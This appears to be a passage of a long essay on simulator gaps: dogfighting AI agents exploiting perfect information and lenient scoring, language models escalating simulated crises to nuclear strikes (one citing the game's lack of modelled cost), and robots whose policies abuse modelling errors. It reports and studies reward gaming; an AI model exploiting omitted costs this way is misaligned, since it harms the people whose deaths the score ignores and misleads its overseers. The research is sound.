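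These rules exist to keep pilots from killing colleagues in training, so they don't show that the tactic would fail in a war. The U.S. Navy's training text *Air Combat Maneuvering* says that in real combat a pilot must also consider the adversary when deciding how much distance to keep. The case against the tactic has to rest on its danger. A head-on pass exposes both aircraft to each other's guns and leaves little time to avoid a crash. An agent could win in the simulator with almost no health left, but a real jet that had just flown through cannon fire might not get home.

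The contest also gave each agent a new aircraft for every fight, much as the Traveller organisers restored EURISKO's fleet after each battle. Heron engineer Ben Bell told Sandboxx News (*AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*) that the agent would take a 51 per cent chance of a kill as it approached an even merge. That is sensible when a win and a loss count equally and the next fight starts afresh, but much less so for a pilot who hopes to fly again. Even at Heron's rate of 16 wins in 20 in the final, an aircraft would have only about a one-in-three chance of winning five fights in a row.

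Part of this is a badly chosen goal, since the simulator did represent the loss of an aircraft but the score penalized it only lightly. Bell said that his team could adjust the agent to put more weight on its own safety. For a cheap drone, the light penalty may even be about right. Edward Hunt, an aviation analyst, suggests in *Welcome to the future of air combat* that software like Heron's would be very useful for an uncrewed aircraft or a missile. But changing the agent's priorities would not address the risk of collision if the simulator let two jets pass through each other unharmed. It is unclear from the published description whether it did.

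### Perfect information

Most importantly, the simulator left out uncertainty about the opponent. It gave each agent the opponent's position, speed, orientation and remaining health fifty times a second, with no sensor noise. Justin Mock, an F-16 pilot who commentated on the final, called the agent's aim "superhuman" but told Aviation Today (2020) that such perfect information is never available in actual combat. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor interviewed by Sandboxx News, said the hardest part of a dogfight is perceiving what the adversary is doing.

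Aiming depended heavily on this because the cone extended only one degree to either side of the nose. One degree is about 52 feet at 3,000 feet, roughly the length of an F-16, and about 17 feet at 1,000 feet. A 50-foot sideways error in the target's estimated position would therefore lead to bad aim at any range the gun can reach. A delay of a tenth of a second is just as harmful, because a target crossing at 500 feet per second moves 50 feet in that time.

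Lockheed's team ran into a small version of this problem inside the simulator. When they moved their agent to a different type of graphics processor, its outputs changed by about a millionth. Over thousands of control decisions, the difference grew until some wins became losses. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places. Fights between well-matched agents are probably sensitive to almost any change, so the episode does not prove that PHANG-MAN flew badly under uncertainty. But a real aircraft's sensors make errors far larger than a millionth, and Pope and colleagues listed imperfect and partial information among the things to add to the simulator.

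DeMay and colleagues designed Banger's virtual-reality headset to match the information that the agent received, and it marked the opponent's direction even when the other aircraft was out of view. He still had to take this in by eye, through a headset that pilots don't normally train with. Banger also benefited because the simulator left out the physical strain of his turns at nine times the force of gravity, which would have been exhausting in a real cockpit.

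The simulation also left out missiles, radar, wingmen, other threats, fuel concerns, and rules of engagement, according to Hunt. He argues that the agent's focus on the next five to ten seconds would almost certainly lose a real battle with many aircraft. The scoring rule set no limit on ammunition, but a real F-16 carries only enough for about five seconds of firing. Its shells also take time to arrive, so the pilot has to aim ahead of a crossing target.

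### A "weird digital artifact"?

Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed Air Combat Evolution, was cautious about the result. He told reporters that modelling and simulation is "doomed to succeed" and that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered. He also mentioned "peculiar behaviors" in the fights.

Javorsek raised a possibility but did not identify a particular fault. Much of Heron's success can be explained without a hidden fault, because the published scoring rewards an accurate agent for pressing a frontal attack, and the simulator supplied the information needed to aim accurately. Lockheed's policies also learned to attack head on in the same simulator, so a quirk of Heron's own software is unlikely to explain the tactic. Both agents could still have exploited a quirk of the simulator.

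The agent's advantages would not all fare alike on a real aircraft:

| Advantage in the contest | In a real aircraft |
|---|---|
| Adjusting the controls 50 times a second without tiring | Remains, apart from delays in the sensors and controls |
| No body to suffer in hard turns | Remains only if nobody is aboard |
| Holding the nose within one degree of the target | Depends on how well the sensors locate the target |
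| Knowing exactly where the opponent is, even behind | Disappears, unless the opponent shares its position |
| Accepting near-even odds in a head-on pass | Remains possible, at the cost of many lost aircraft |

The advantage in the first row is a real strength that would help a machine pilot even in a simulator with no gaps. We can't tell from the contest how much of the 5–0 score came from it, because the agent had all five advantages in every fight. A rematch in which the agent received noisy and delayed positions would have been easy to run and would have given some idea of how much it contributed.

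### The X-62A flights

*Air Combat Simulation and Training* (Javorsek, 2021) described a plan to move the software from simulation to small drones, then to the L-39 training jet and the F-16D. *Shield AI buys company whose AI beat a fighter pilot* (Barnett, 2021) reported that Shield AI bought Heron in July 2021. Shield AI became one of the programme's industrial partners, along with Lockheed Martin and EpiSci, which, like Heron, had entered the contest. The work therefore kept much of the contest's expertise, but the software that later flew was not simply the agent that had beaten Banger.

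The test aircraft was the X-62A, an F-16D modified so that its computers can imitate the handling of other aircraft. AI agents first flew it in December 2022, against simulated opponents. Ryan Hefron, who had succeeded Javorsek as programme manager, said afterwards that the team had found no major problems but saw some differences from the simulated results. In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 over California. The Air Force announced this fight in the spring of 2024, which Smithsonian magazine's *Does a Fighter Pilot Have to Be Human?* (2024) gives as the date of the fight itself.

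Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to take control, but AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that they never had to in 21 test flights, even during fast manoeuvres close to the other aircraft. The test team began with defensive positions, moved on to offensive ones, and only then tried nose-to-nose passes, in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from a collision. The distance was still four times the 500-foot minimum in the training rules. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022) had kept both that minimum and the limit on head-on gun attacks.

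The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights, according to DARPA's announcement in April 2024. This figure is a poor measure of the reality gap because it doesn't separate retrained policies from changes to safety checks or to the links with the aircraft's systems. It does show that the team had to keep working on the software after it left the simulator. The Air Force was confident enough in the result to let its Secretary, Frank Kendall, ride in the aircraft on 2 May 2024, a flight that Johns Hopkins APL helped to prepare.

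The flights are good evidence that AI agents developed in simulation can control a real fighter close to another one without an emergency. They are much weaker evidence about who would win, because the Air Force did not disclose the winner of the 2023 engagements and a reality gap can't be calculated from the simulated score alone. How the agent located its opponent also matters. If the crewed F-16 transmitted its position, the agent would still have had much of the information that the 2020 simulator provided.

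The flights also could not test Heron's winning tactic, because the simulated gun did most of its damage inside 2,000 feet and the X-62A's nose-to-nose passes came no closer than that.

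## Language models in simulated international crises

EURISKO and the dogfighting agents found the gaps in their simulators through thousands of practice fights. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and then tuned to follow instructions, usually reads a wargame's scenario and picks an action without any practice. Researchers have repeatedly seen such models escalate simulated crises, sometimes as far as nuclear war. One possible explanation is that the games leave out the dead, the voters at home and the fact that nobody can restart a real war, so escalation carries no penalty for the model. But human players know that nobody will die, and they don't always escalate in the same way.

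### How a crisis game runs

In a prompt, the researcher tells the model which country it leads or advises, what has happened so far, what is at stake and which actions it can take. The model replies with a choice and usually its reasons. In longer games, a program works out the consequences from fixed rules, adds them to the prompt and requests the next move. Some games keep score, while others only record the choices. Any of these stages can leave out something that would matter in a real crisis. The prompt might not mention civilians, the list of actions might lack a realistic compromise, and the scoring might count territory but not lives.

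*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reported an early result of this kind. In its game, eight simulated countries chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). All five models tested showed some escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. No human teams played the same game, so it was unclear whether people would have done better.

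### The same crisis played by experts

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 people who had academic, military, intelligence or government backgrounds. They divided the participants into 48 teams. Each team advised an American president in a crisis set in 2026, in which a US carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation with China.

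The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. In the first move, teams recommended when to open fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice and that it had misfired, causing casualties among the Chinese militia. In the second move they recommended what to do next. Their first choices had no effect on the second scenario.

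The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with far more capable ones. A single model played a whole team by writing a discussion among six players with assigned ages and careers, then stating the team's decision. It played 80 games in each configuration.

For 16 of the 21 actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the human teams chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With 48 human teams, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the newer models were no closer to the experts than GPT-3.5 was.

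The models were more aggressive than the experts in some choices and less aggressive in others. In the first move, all three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for targeting. In the second, all three were more likely to increase defence production. GPT-3.5 was also more likely to call up reserves or begin a draft, GPT-4 to use domestic intelligence and GPT-4o to use special operations. Even after a de-escalatory first move, the experts had a 65 per cent chance of acting aggressively in the second, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and about 85 per cent for the other two models.

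Some changes in the models' behaviour had nothing to do with omitted costs. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, although one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. The length of the simulated discussion also mattered, even though it didn't change which costs the game left out. With no discussion, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts. Longer discussions brought them closer to the experts' level but tended to make GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts.

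The discussions were poor, with short statements and hardly any disagreement. Describing all the players as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the decisions. So to the extent that the models matched the experts' average choices, they did so without representing the people who made them.

The experts and the models played the same incomplete game, so the omission alone cannot explain why they chose differently. It could still explain part of the difference if the experts used their own knowledge to account for the missing consequences, much as human Traveller players applied real naval principles to the game's rules. The omission could also have made both groups more aggressive than they would be in a real crisis. Comparing the models with the experts can't rule this out, because the experts also knew it was a game.

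### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a much longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in total.

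He reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95 per cent of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear actions.

The 95 per cent figure counts everything from the first tactical strike upwards on Payne's scale, including two options described as threats or preparations. The game also had random accidents, which always replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that there were 46 of them. They caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. An accident could also turn a nuclear threat into a strike, so some of the tactical strikes may not have been deliberate.

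The models' stated reasons were mostly about credibility and lost opportunities. Claude wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide" would see that pressure worked. GPT-5.2, facing a deadline, wrote that conventional forces alone were unlikely to recover its territory. Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool.

Many of these reasons were already in the prompts. In one scenario, backing down would trigger a cascade of challenges to a declining power. In another, success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent could finish preparing. Claude justified pressing its advantage by citing an "instruction" that the opportunity might not come again.

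The rules also rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. Threats against cities counted for much less until either side had used a tactical weapon. Combat reduced each side's military forces, but the simulation did not count civilian deaths. The models saw the results of earlier turns but never saw the numerical scale. Every game had a winner, including those that ended in all-out nuclear war.

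So the game combined an omission with a rule that rewarded escalation. The rule would have favoured the more violent side even if the text had described every casualty.

GPT-5.2's results are the clearest sign that something besides the omission of civilian deaths from the scoring affected the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline, though the scoring left out civilian deaths in both. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the whole cause.

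In *Shall we play a game?*, an essay about the study, Payne (2026) adds that the models showed little horror even though he had reminded them of the devastating implications. This is some evidence against the idea that they escalated only because nobody mentioned the consequences. However, the scenario texts focus on the destruction of the model's own country and leave out the enemy's civilians. GPT-5.2 still tried to limit its strikes to military targets and avoid population centres, although this earned it no credit under the rules.

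### Instructions, training text and missing costs

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear wargames, suggest another cause in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). They argue that the models' training text contains far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials' private doubts seldom reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it.

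The effect of instructions is better supported. In a newer experiment described in War on the Rocks, models kept finding ways out of a crisis, even after the researchers gave one side tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use rose sharply only when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a dispute over Greenland and found them similarly sensitive to instructions. A prompt that encouraged coercion raised the escalation rate from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent, while the rate was 10.9 per cent with a prompt that invoked a binding norm of international law.

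Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 76 escalation scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, as single questions with five possible answers and no score. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, and nuclear threats or use in 8 to 23 per cent. That looks very different from Payne's 95 per cent, but his figure is per game. His games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, there would be at least one strike in

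$$1 - 0.98^{31} \approx 47\%$$

of the games. The length of the game therefore accounts for a good part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

Leo Keay's RUSI article *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations with more concrete scenarios, in which the model had to explicitly weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear use was mostly limited and typically began when a side was about to lose the conventional war. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players, but gives no rates to compare.

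The most direct evidence about omitted costs comes from a much simpler game. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country called Alpha on the last move of a contest over a fictional resource. Alpha has nuclear weapons and its opponent, Beta, cannot retaliate. A launch eliminates Beta and wins at once. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect to win and does not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each version 30 times, with these results for five of the models in English:

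| Model | Launches when losing | When level | When already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |

In one run with a Japanese prompt, GPT-5.2's stated reasons for launching included the fact that the game modelled no cost. This is clearly an omission exploit. It is also a cost-shifting one, because in the real world the launch would get Alpha its resource and kill Beta's people.

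Other models considered consequences that the simulation left out. When Claude Sonnet was already winning, it used words such as "civilians" or "moral" in 13 of its 30 English answers, and launched in only one of those. It launched in 11 of the other 17. In a separate test, telling it to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93 to 37 per cent, even though the rest of the prompt stayed in English. The model writes its reasons and its decision together, so the moral words may not have caused the restraint. There was also no human baseline, and many people might launch in a board game.

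These results suggest that leaving out deaths lets a model escalate without penalty, but that whether it does so depends a lot on the instructions and rules. Neither Touchent's test nor Jensen and colleagues' penalized GPT-5.2 for casualties, yet it launched every time in Touchent's English game and chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers in the other test.

### An experiment that would isolate the cause

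A better test would give the same game to models and human experts in three versions:

| Version | What the players read | What decides the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | The ordinary scenario | Territory |
| Stated | The scenario, plus the expected deaths on both sides for each action | Territory |
| Scored | The same text as in the stated version, plus the new scoring rule | Territory, minus a penalty for deaths |

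Let $r_M$ and $r_H$ be the rates at which models and humans use nuclear weapons. The amount by which stating the deaths narrows the gap between them is

$$\left(r_M^{\text{left out}} - r_M^{\text{stated}}\right) - \left(r_H^{\text{left out}} - r_H^{\text{stated}}\right).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that stating the deaths lowers the models' rate from 60 to 25 per cent and the experts' from 20 to 15 per cent. The gap between them would shrink by 30 percentage points, from 40 to 10. This would suggest that the experts had already been allowing for most of the deaths and that the models had not.

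If the models changed their behaviour only in the scored version, they would be following the score despite having read about the deaths, and the choice of goal would be the main problem. The size of the penalty matters because a large enough one would deter any player who cared only about winning. If neither change made much difference, the training text or the rest of the prompt would be a more likely cause. Researchers could check the prompt by running every version with and without an instruction to win.

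The experiment would also need a version with an equally long but irrelevant passage, to check whether any extra text changes the models' choices. It would need separate versions to test domestic politics and irreversibility. For irreversibility, each new game could start where the last one ended, with the same ruined cities and depleted armies. A list of deaths might also lead a model to treat the game as a likely test, a problem discussed in the section on simulated shops.

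Models can play thousands of games, but experts are scarce. If Lamparth and colleagues' 48 teams were split across the three versions, each version would have 16 teams, enough to reliably detect only a difference of roughly 50 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues also call for expert answers to their scenarios. Single questions like theirs would be an easier place to start, because one expert could answer many of them in the time a team takes to play one game.

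## Robots that learn to walk in simulation

Researchers who train walking robots can add one missing effect to the simulator, train a new policy, and see whether a real robot behaves differently. The crisis games still lack this kind of test. With robots, the result is usually clear, because a real robot tends to fall over if its gait depends on something the simulator omits.

Robots train in simulation because reinforcement learning takes a lot of practice. One four-legged robot described below practised walking for nine simulated days, which took four hours of computing. A real robot would have needed nine days, plus repairs after its falls. The simulation runs on a *physics engine*, a program that calculates how solid bodies move when forces act on them. Many times a second, the policy reads the simulated sensors and chooses a target angle for each joint. The simulated motors apply torque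 (twisting force) to reach those angles, and the engine calculates how the body moves.

### Instant motors, simple floors and no delay

The motors are often the least realistic part of the simulation. As Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a review of the field, most simulators assume that a motor produces the requested torque instantly and in exact proportion to the command. A real motor takes time to respond. Its gears have some play, its electronics cap the current, and it weakens as the battery runs down. Without these limits, a simulated robot can easily throw a leg forward and reverse it a moment later. If such movements add a little speed or balance, the policy will learn to make them, even though real hardware can't follow. The review describes such policies as "abusing modeling inaccuracies".

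Simulated floors are also simpler than real ones. To save computing time, physics engines often model a footfall as a few points touching a hard surface, with a simple friction rule. Real materials deform, and their grip changes as the foot starts to slide. A policy can come to depend on grip that only the simulated floor provides.

Missing delay causes trouble even when the motors are strong enough. Suppose a robot corrects its balance in proportion to the tilt it senses. If $x$ is the tilt, $k$ the strength of the correction and $\tau$ the delay before a correction takes effect, then

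$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t-\tau).$$

With no delay, a larger $k$ always removes the tilt faster, so training pushes $k$ up. With a delay $\tau$, the robot is correcting a tilt it had a moment ago. It starts to overshoot once $k\tau$ exceeds about 0.37, and beyond about 1.57 each swing is larger than the last. For a delay of 17 milliseconds, those limits are $k = 22$ and $k = 92$ per second. A policy with $k = 200$ would remove tilt very quickly in a simulator without delay, but would make the real robot swing further and further. Near the upper limit, the robot would swing back and forth about 15 times a second, which would look like violent shaking. A real robot has many joints and several delays, so these numbers are only illustrative.

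### Minitaur: adding a motor and a delay

In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran into these problems with Minitaur, a four-legged robot with two motors per leg. Their reward increased with the distance covered, minus a small penalty for energy use. In the standard version of the Bullet physics engine, the policy learned a slow walk, but the real robot fell immediately when using it. Tan and colleagues suspect that Bullet's motor model damped fast movement too heavily, so the simulator made moving fast too hard while making balance too easy.

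At each time step, Bullet's motor model made the joint satisfy the command by the end of the step. A real controller can only react to where the joint is now, so strong corrections that stay stable in Bullet can make a real motor oscillate. Tan and colleagues replaced this with the equations of an electric motor:

$$I = \frac{V - K\omega}{R}, \qquad T = KI.$$

Here $V$ is the supplied voltage, $\omega$ the turning speed, $R$ the electrical resistance, $I$ the current, $T$ the torque and $K$ a constant of the motor. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply, so it has less torque available the faster it turns. This model still overestimated the torque at high currents, where a real motor's torque levels off, and the real robot often sank down or could not lift its feet. Tan and colleagues therefore replaced the straight-line relation between current and torque with one that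 flattens out.

To measure the delay, the researchers sent a motor a brief pulse and timed how long the sensors took to report the movement. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the chip that controlled the motors and usually 15 to 19 for the computer that ran the policy. They then stored past sensor readings in the simulator and gave the policy readings as old as those it would get on the real robot.

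With the improved simulator, the policy learned to gallop without anyone specifying a gait, and the real robot galloped too, reaching 1.18 metres per second against 1.34 in simulation. For a second gait, a trot, the researchers supplied a rough leg movement and let the policy learn to keep the robot balanced. The real trot was faster than the simulated one, at 0.60 metres per second against 0.50.

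Tan and colleagues used the trot to measure how much each change helped. They trained 100 policies in each of three simulators, took the three with the highest simulated reward from each, and ran each of those three times on the robot:

| Simulator used for training | Reward in simulation | Reward on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bullet | Good | Poor |
| Standard Bullet, with random pushes | Good | Poor |
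| Improved motor and delay, with random pushes | Good | Similar to simulation |

The difference between the two rewards was large for the first two simulators and small for the third. Choosing the policies with the best simulated scores normally exaggerates this difference because of the optimizer's curse, so the close match in the last row is impressive. The middle row shows that pushing the simulated robot around did not make up for the bad motor model, although it forced the policy to learn to recover its balance. The policies did not work on the robot when the researchers left out either the motor model or the delay.

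### ANYmal: learning the motor from data

Minitaur's motors drive its legs directly, which makes them fairly easy to describe with equations. ANYmal, a dog-sized robot weighing about 32 kilograms, has a spring between each motor and its joint. An earlier attempt to model such a joint needed nearly a hundred parameters. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues instead learned the joint's behaviour from data in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019).

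The researchers made the robot's feet trace waves at 1 to 25 cycles per second, disturbed it by hand, and recorded its 12 joints 400 times a second, collecting over a million samples in less than four minutes. They then trained a small neural network to predict the torque at a joint from its speed and from the difference between its commanded and actual angles. The network received these values for the present moment and for 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier, so that it could infer unmeasured quantities such as the state of the motor's internal controller. When the robot was trained in simulation, this network replaced the simulated motors, and ordinary physics equations handled the body and the floor.

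The network's typical error was 0.74 newton-metres, on joints that can produce up to 40. A model that assumed an ideal motor, which responds instantly, had a typical error of 3.55. When Hwangbo and colleagues checked the network on data from the finished walking and running policies, its error rose to 0.97, because those policies moved the joints in ways the original waves had not fully covered. The ideal-motor model's error rose to 5.74.

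Hwangbo and colleagues also trained policies with the ideal motor model and a hand-built one, using the same training procedure. With either policy, the real robot could not take a single step without falling. Its limbs shook violently, which they attribute to inaccurately modelled delays. With the policy trained on the learned motor model, ANYmal ran at 1.5 metres per second, compared with 1.58 in simulation, and beat its previous speed record by 25 per cent.

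The hand-built model's failure is more surprising because the model included friction, several sources of delay and the actual code that runs inside the motor unit, and the researchers had tuned it for more than a week. So a simulator has to model an effect accurately over the range of movements the policy will use, not just include it.

### Measuring the robot

*System identification* means fitting a model to measurements of a real machine. Engineers write equations for the machine, run experiments on it, and adjust the numbers in the equations until the predictions match the results. Tan and colleagues took a Minitaur apart to weigh and measure its pieces. *Booster Lab* (2026) describes a similar step for a humanoid robot. Its developers measured how much torque each motor could produce at different speeds and set the simulated limits to match. They also added the inertia of the motors'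 spinning parts, which gears multiply by the square of the gear ratio. With a ratio of 10, a spinning part adds a hundred times its own inertia to the joint.

Measurements go out of date as parts wear, temperatures change and batteries drain. They can also be ambiguous. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a block, where the resistance could come from the block's weight or from high friction. Both explanations fit the data, but they lead to different predictions about lifting the block.

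Measuring a parameter more accurately doesn't help when the equation that uses it is wrong. Minitaur's motor constants came from the manufacturer's specification, but its legs still sagged until Tan and colleagues changed the equation relating current to torque.

### Making unreliable features useless

Another approach is to accept that parts of the simulator are wrong and stop the agent from depending on them. Nick Jakobi developed this approach in the 1990s for controllers bred by artificial evolution, which keeps and varies the best performers in each generation. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) separates the real interactions that a simulator deliberately models from the arbitrary details that merely complete it. The designer varies the arbitrary details at random from one trial to the next. A controller that uses them scores well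 in some trials and badly in others, so evolution favours controllers that ignore them. The designer also varies the modelled interactions slightly, so that controllers evolve to tolerate small errors.

In one of Jakobi's tests, a small wheeled robot in a T-shaped maze had to remember which side a light had been on and turn that way at the junction. He simulated the maze as two straight corridors and moved the robot from one to the other when it reached the junction. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze had an opening. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest, and the controllers learned not to rely on them.

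The variation has to happen between trials. In an earlier study, *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey added more sensor and motor noise to the simulation than the real robot had, and kept it at the same level in every trial. Some controllers evolved to use the noise and failed on the real robot, which had less of it.

In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi applied the method to a walking robot with eight legs and sixteen motors. He modelled only the movements that occur in successful walking and did not calculate what happens when legs collide or the belly drags on the floor. In his simulator, even a raised leg pushed the robot along, though less the higher it was. This is physically wrong, but it led to the right gait because, to go as fast as possible, a controller had to lift the legs that were swinging back into position and keep the others firmly on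 the ground. After about 3,500 generations, which took 14 hours, the controllers worked on the real robot. Jakobi judged this by watching the robot, because it had no sensors to record its leg positions.

Jakobi hypothesised that with enough of the right variation, it would not matter how inaccurate or incomplete a simulator was. The method depends heavily on the designer, who has to know which interactions the task needs and find all the simulator's arbitrary details. Jakobi admits that these can be hard to spot. With too much variation, no successful controller evolves. The method also suits sensors better than motors, since a controller can ignore an unreliable sensor but has to act through its motors even when they are unreliable.

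Tan and colleagues found a modern case in which ignoring some sensors helped. Policies that received Minitaur's motor angles as well as its tilt scored higher in simulation but did worse on the real robot than policies that received only the tilt and its rate of change.

### Randomising the simulator's parameters

In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues trace today's *domain randomisation* back to Jakobi's work. The term refers to the technique, described earlier, of training one policy across many versions of the simulator, usually with new parameter values from a chosen range for each practice run. For Minitaur, the ranges included 80 to 120 per cent of the measured mass, delays of up to 40 milliseconds, and friction coefficients from 0.5 to 1.25.

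Randomisation sacrifices some performance, because a policy that must work for both a heavy robot and a light one can't be ideal for either. In Tan and colleagues' simulated tests, it made rewards steadier but lower on average. Josifovski, Malmir and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a robot arm in *Analysis of Randomization Effects on Sim2Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. In simulation, policies trained from the start with random delay, torque and noise came within 14 per cent of a standard mathematical solution, while the other training methods came within about 4 per cent. But the fully randomised training produced the best results on the real arm.

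Randomisation cannot add an effect that the simulator lacks. In a typical engine, a foot pressing on the floor with force $N$ grips until the sideways force exceeds $\mu N$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. However many values of $\mu$ the engineer samples, the simulated floor stays hard and only its slipperiness changes. The policy never practises on a floor that sinks under the foot, so it would learn to cope with ice and rubber but could still fall on a soft surface such as a mattress.

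*Crossing the Sim2Real Gap With NVIDIA Isaac Lab* describes early tests of Agility Robotics' humanoid robot, Digit. Some policies walked confidently in simulation, but the real robot slipped and slid wildly. The company warns that a developer can simulate many varied worlds and still miss something that always happens in the real one. Digit's simulations missed what happens when its toes hit the ground. Engineers spent six months finding the causes, which included simplified toe shapes, errors in how energy passed through the motors and transmissions, and unstable calculations for the rods that move the feet.

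Varying one effect in simulation can sometimes protect a policy against another. A policy that has learned to recover from random pushes may also survive a bump that nobody modelled. Hwangbo and colleagues' policies kept working after the team fitted a new drive with a spring three times as stiff. But Minitaur's failures with standard Bullet show that this protection has limits, and an engineer can't find them from the simulator alone.

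### Penalising abrupt actions

Developers also commonly subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the policy's command changes sharply:

$$r'_t = r_t - c\,\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert^2.$$

Here $r_t$ is the original reward, $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, and $c$ sets the size of the penalty. Doubling a change in the command quadruples the penalty, so the policy learns to spread a large movement over several steps. This makes it less dependent on motors that respond instantly, even if the simulated motors still do.

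The engineer has to guess $c$. Hwangbo and colleagues found that weak penalties on torque and joint speed led to unnatural movement, while strong ones made the robot stand still. They solved this by starting with low penalties and raising them once the robot had begun to walk. Even a well-chosen penalty applies equally to all sharp changes, including ones that the hardware could follow and that might prevent a fall. When Hwangbo and colleagues trained ANYmal to get up after falling, they achieved a perfect success rate only after relaxing a limit on joint speed.

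Agility Robotics compares such penalties to duct tape. Its engineers could have penalised whatever Digit was doing when it slipped, but they would not have learned why the real toes behaved differently from the simulated ones. Penalties also pile up and interact unpredictably. After correcting the simulator, Agility needed only a few simple rewards, such as ones for low energy use and symmetry. Six months is a long time to spend on that correction, though, and a penalty may be good enough for a team that needs only one slow gait.

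### Correcting the simulator from real trials

Trials on a real robot can reveal effects that nobody thought to include in the simulator. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer with Neural-Augmented Robot Simulation*, Golemo, Ali Taïga and colleagues use such trials to correct the simulator. They set it to the same state as the real robot, give both the same command, and record the difference between the resulting states. A neural network learns from many such comparisons to predict the difference, and its prediction corrects every simulated step while a policy trains. The researchers tested this on a robot arm that had to touch a moving shield with a pencil. About half an hour of recorded movement was enough for their policies to beat those trained in the uncorrected simulator.

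The correction is less reliable in situations that its training data rarely covers. In another test, Golemo and colleagues used a second simulator in place of the real world and had a simulated arm try to hit a ball into a goal. The arm seldom touched the ball during the random movements used to collect data, so the correction was poor at the moment of contact, and the arm aimed well but hit too softly. The problem is worse for walking robots, because a robot that falls after one step provides little data about running. Engineers therefore have to alternate between collecting data and retraining, and each new policy may move into situations that the last correction did not cover.

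Jiang and Tan (2021), in *Learning an Accurate Physics Simulator via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, keep the engine's physics equations but let friction and motor strength vary with the robot's state, which gives the simulator more freedom than a single adjustable number would. For example, the simulator can imitate a mattress without equations for one by increasing the resistance as a foot presses deeper. With less than ten minutes of data, their policies improved greatly on a soft floor, but that floor was also simulated because the team had little access to real robots in 2020.

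### Humanoids in 2026

Humanoid robots now walk, dance and get up from the floor using policies trained in simulation. *AGILE* (2026) reports that all five of its test tasks worked on real machines. The old problems still appeared during development. The main causes of failure were inaccurate models of motors and contact, and "overly aggressive policies" whose movements real motors could not follow. The developers addressed both by using randomisation and restraining the policies.

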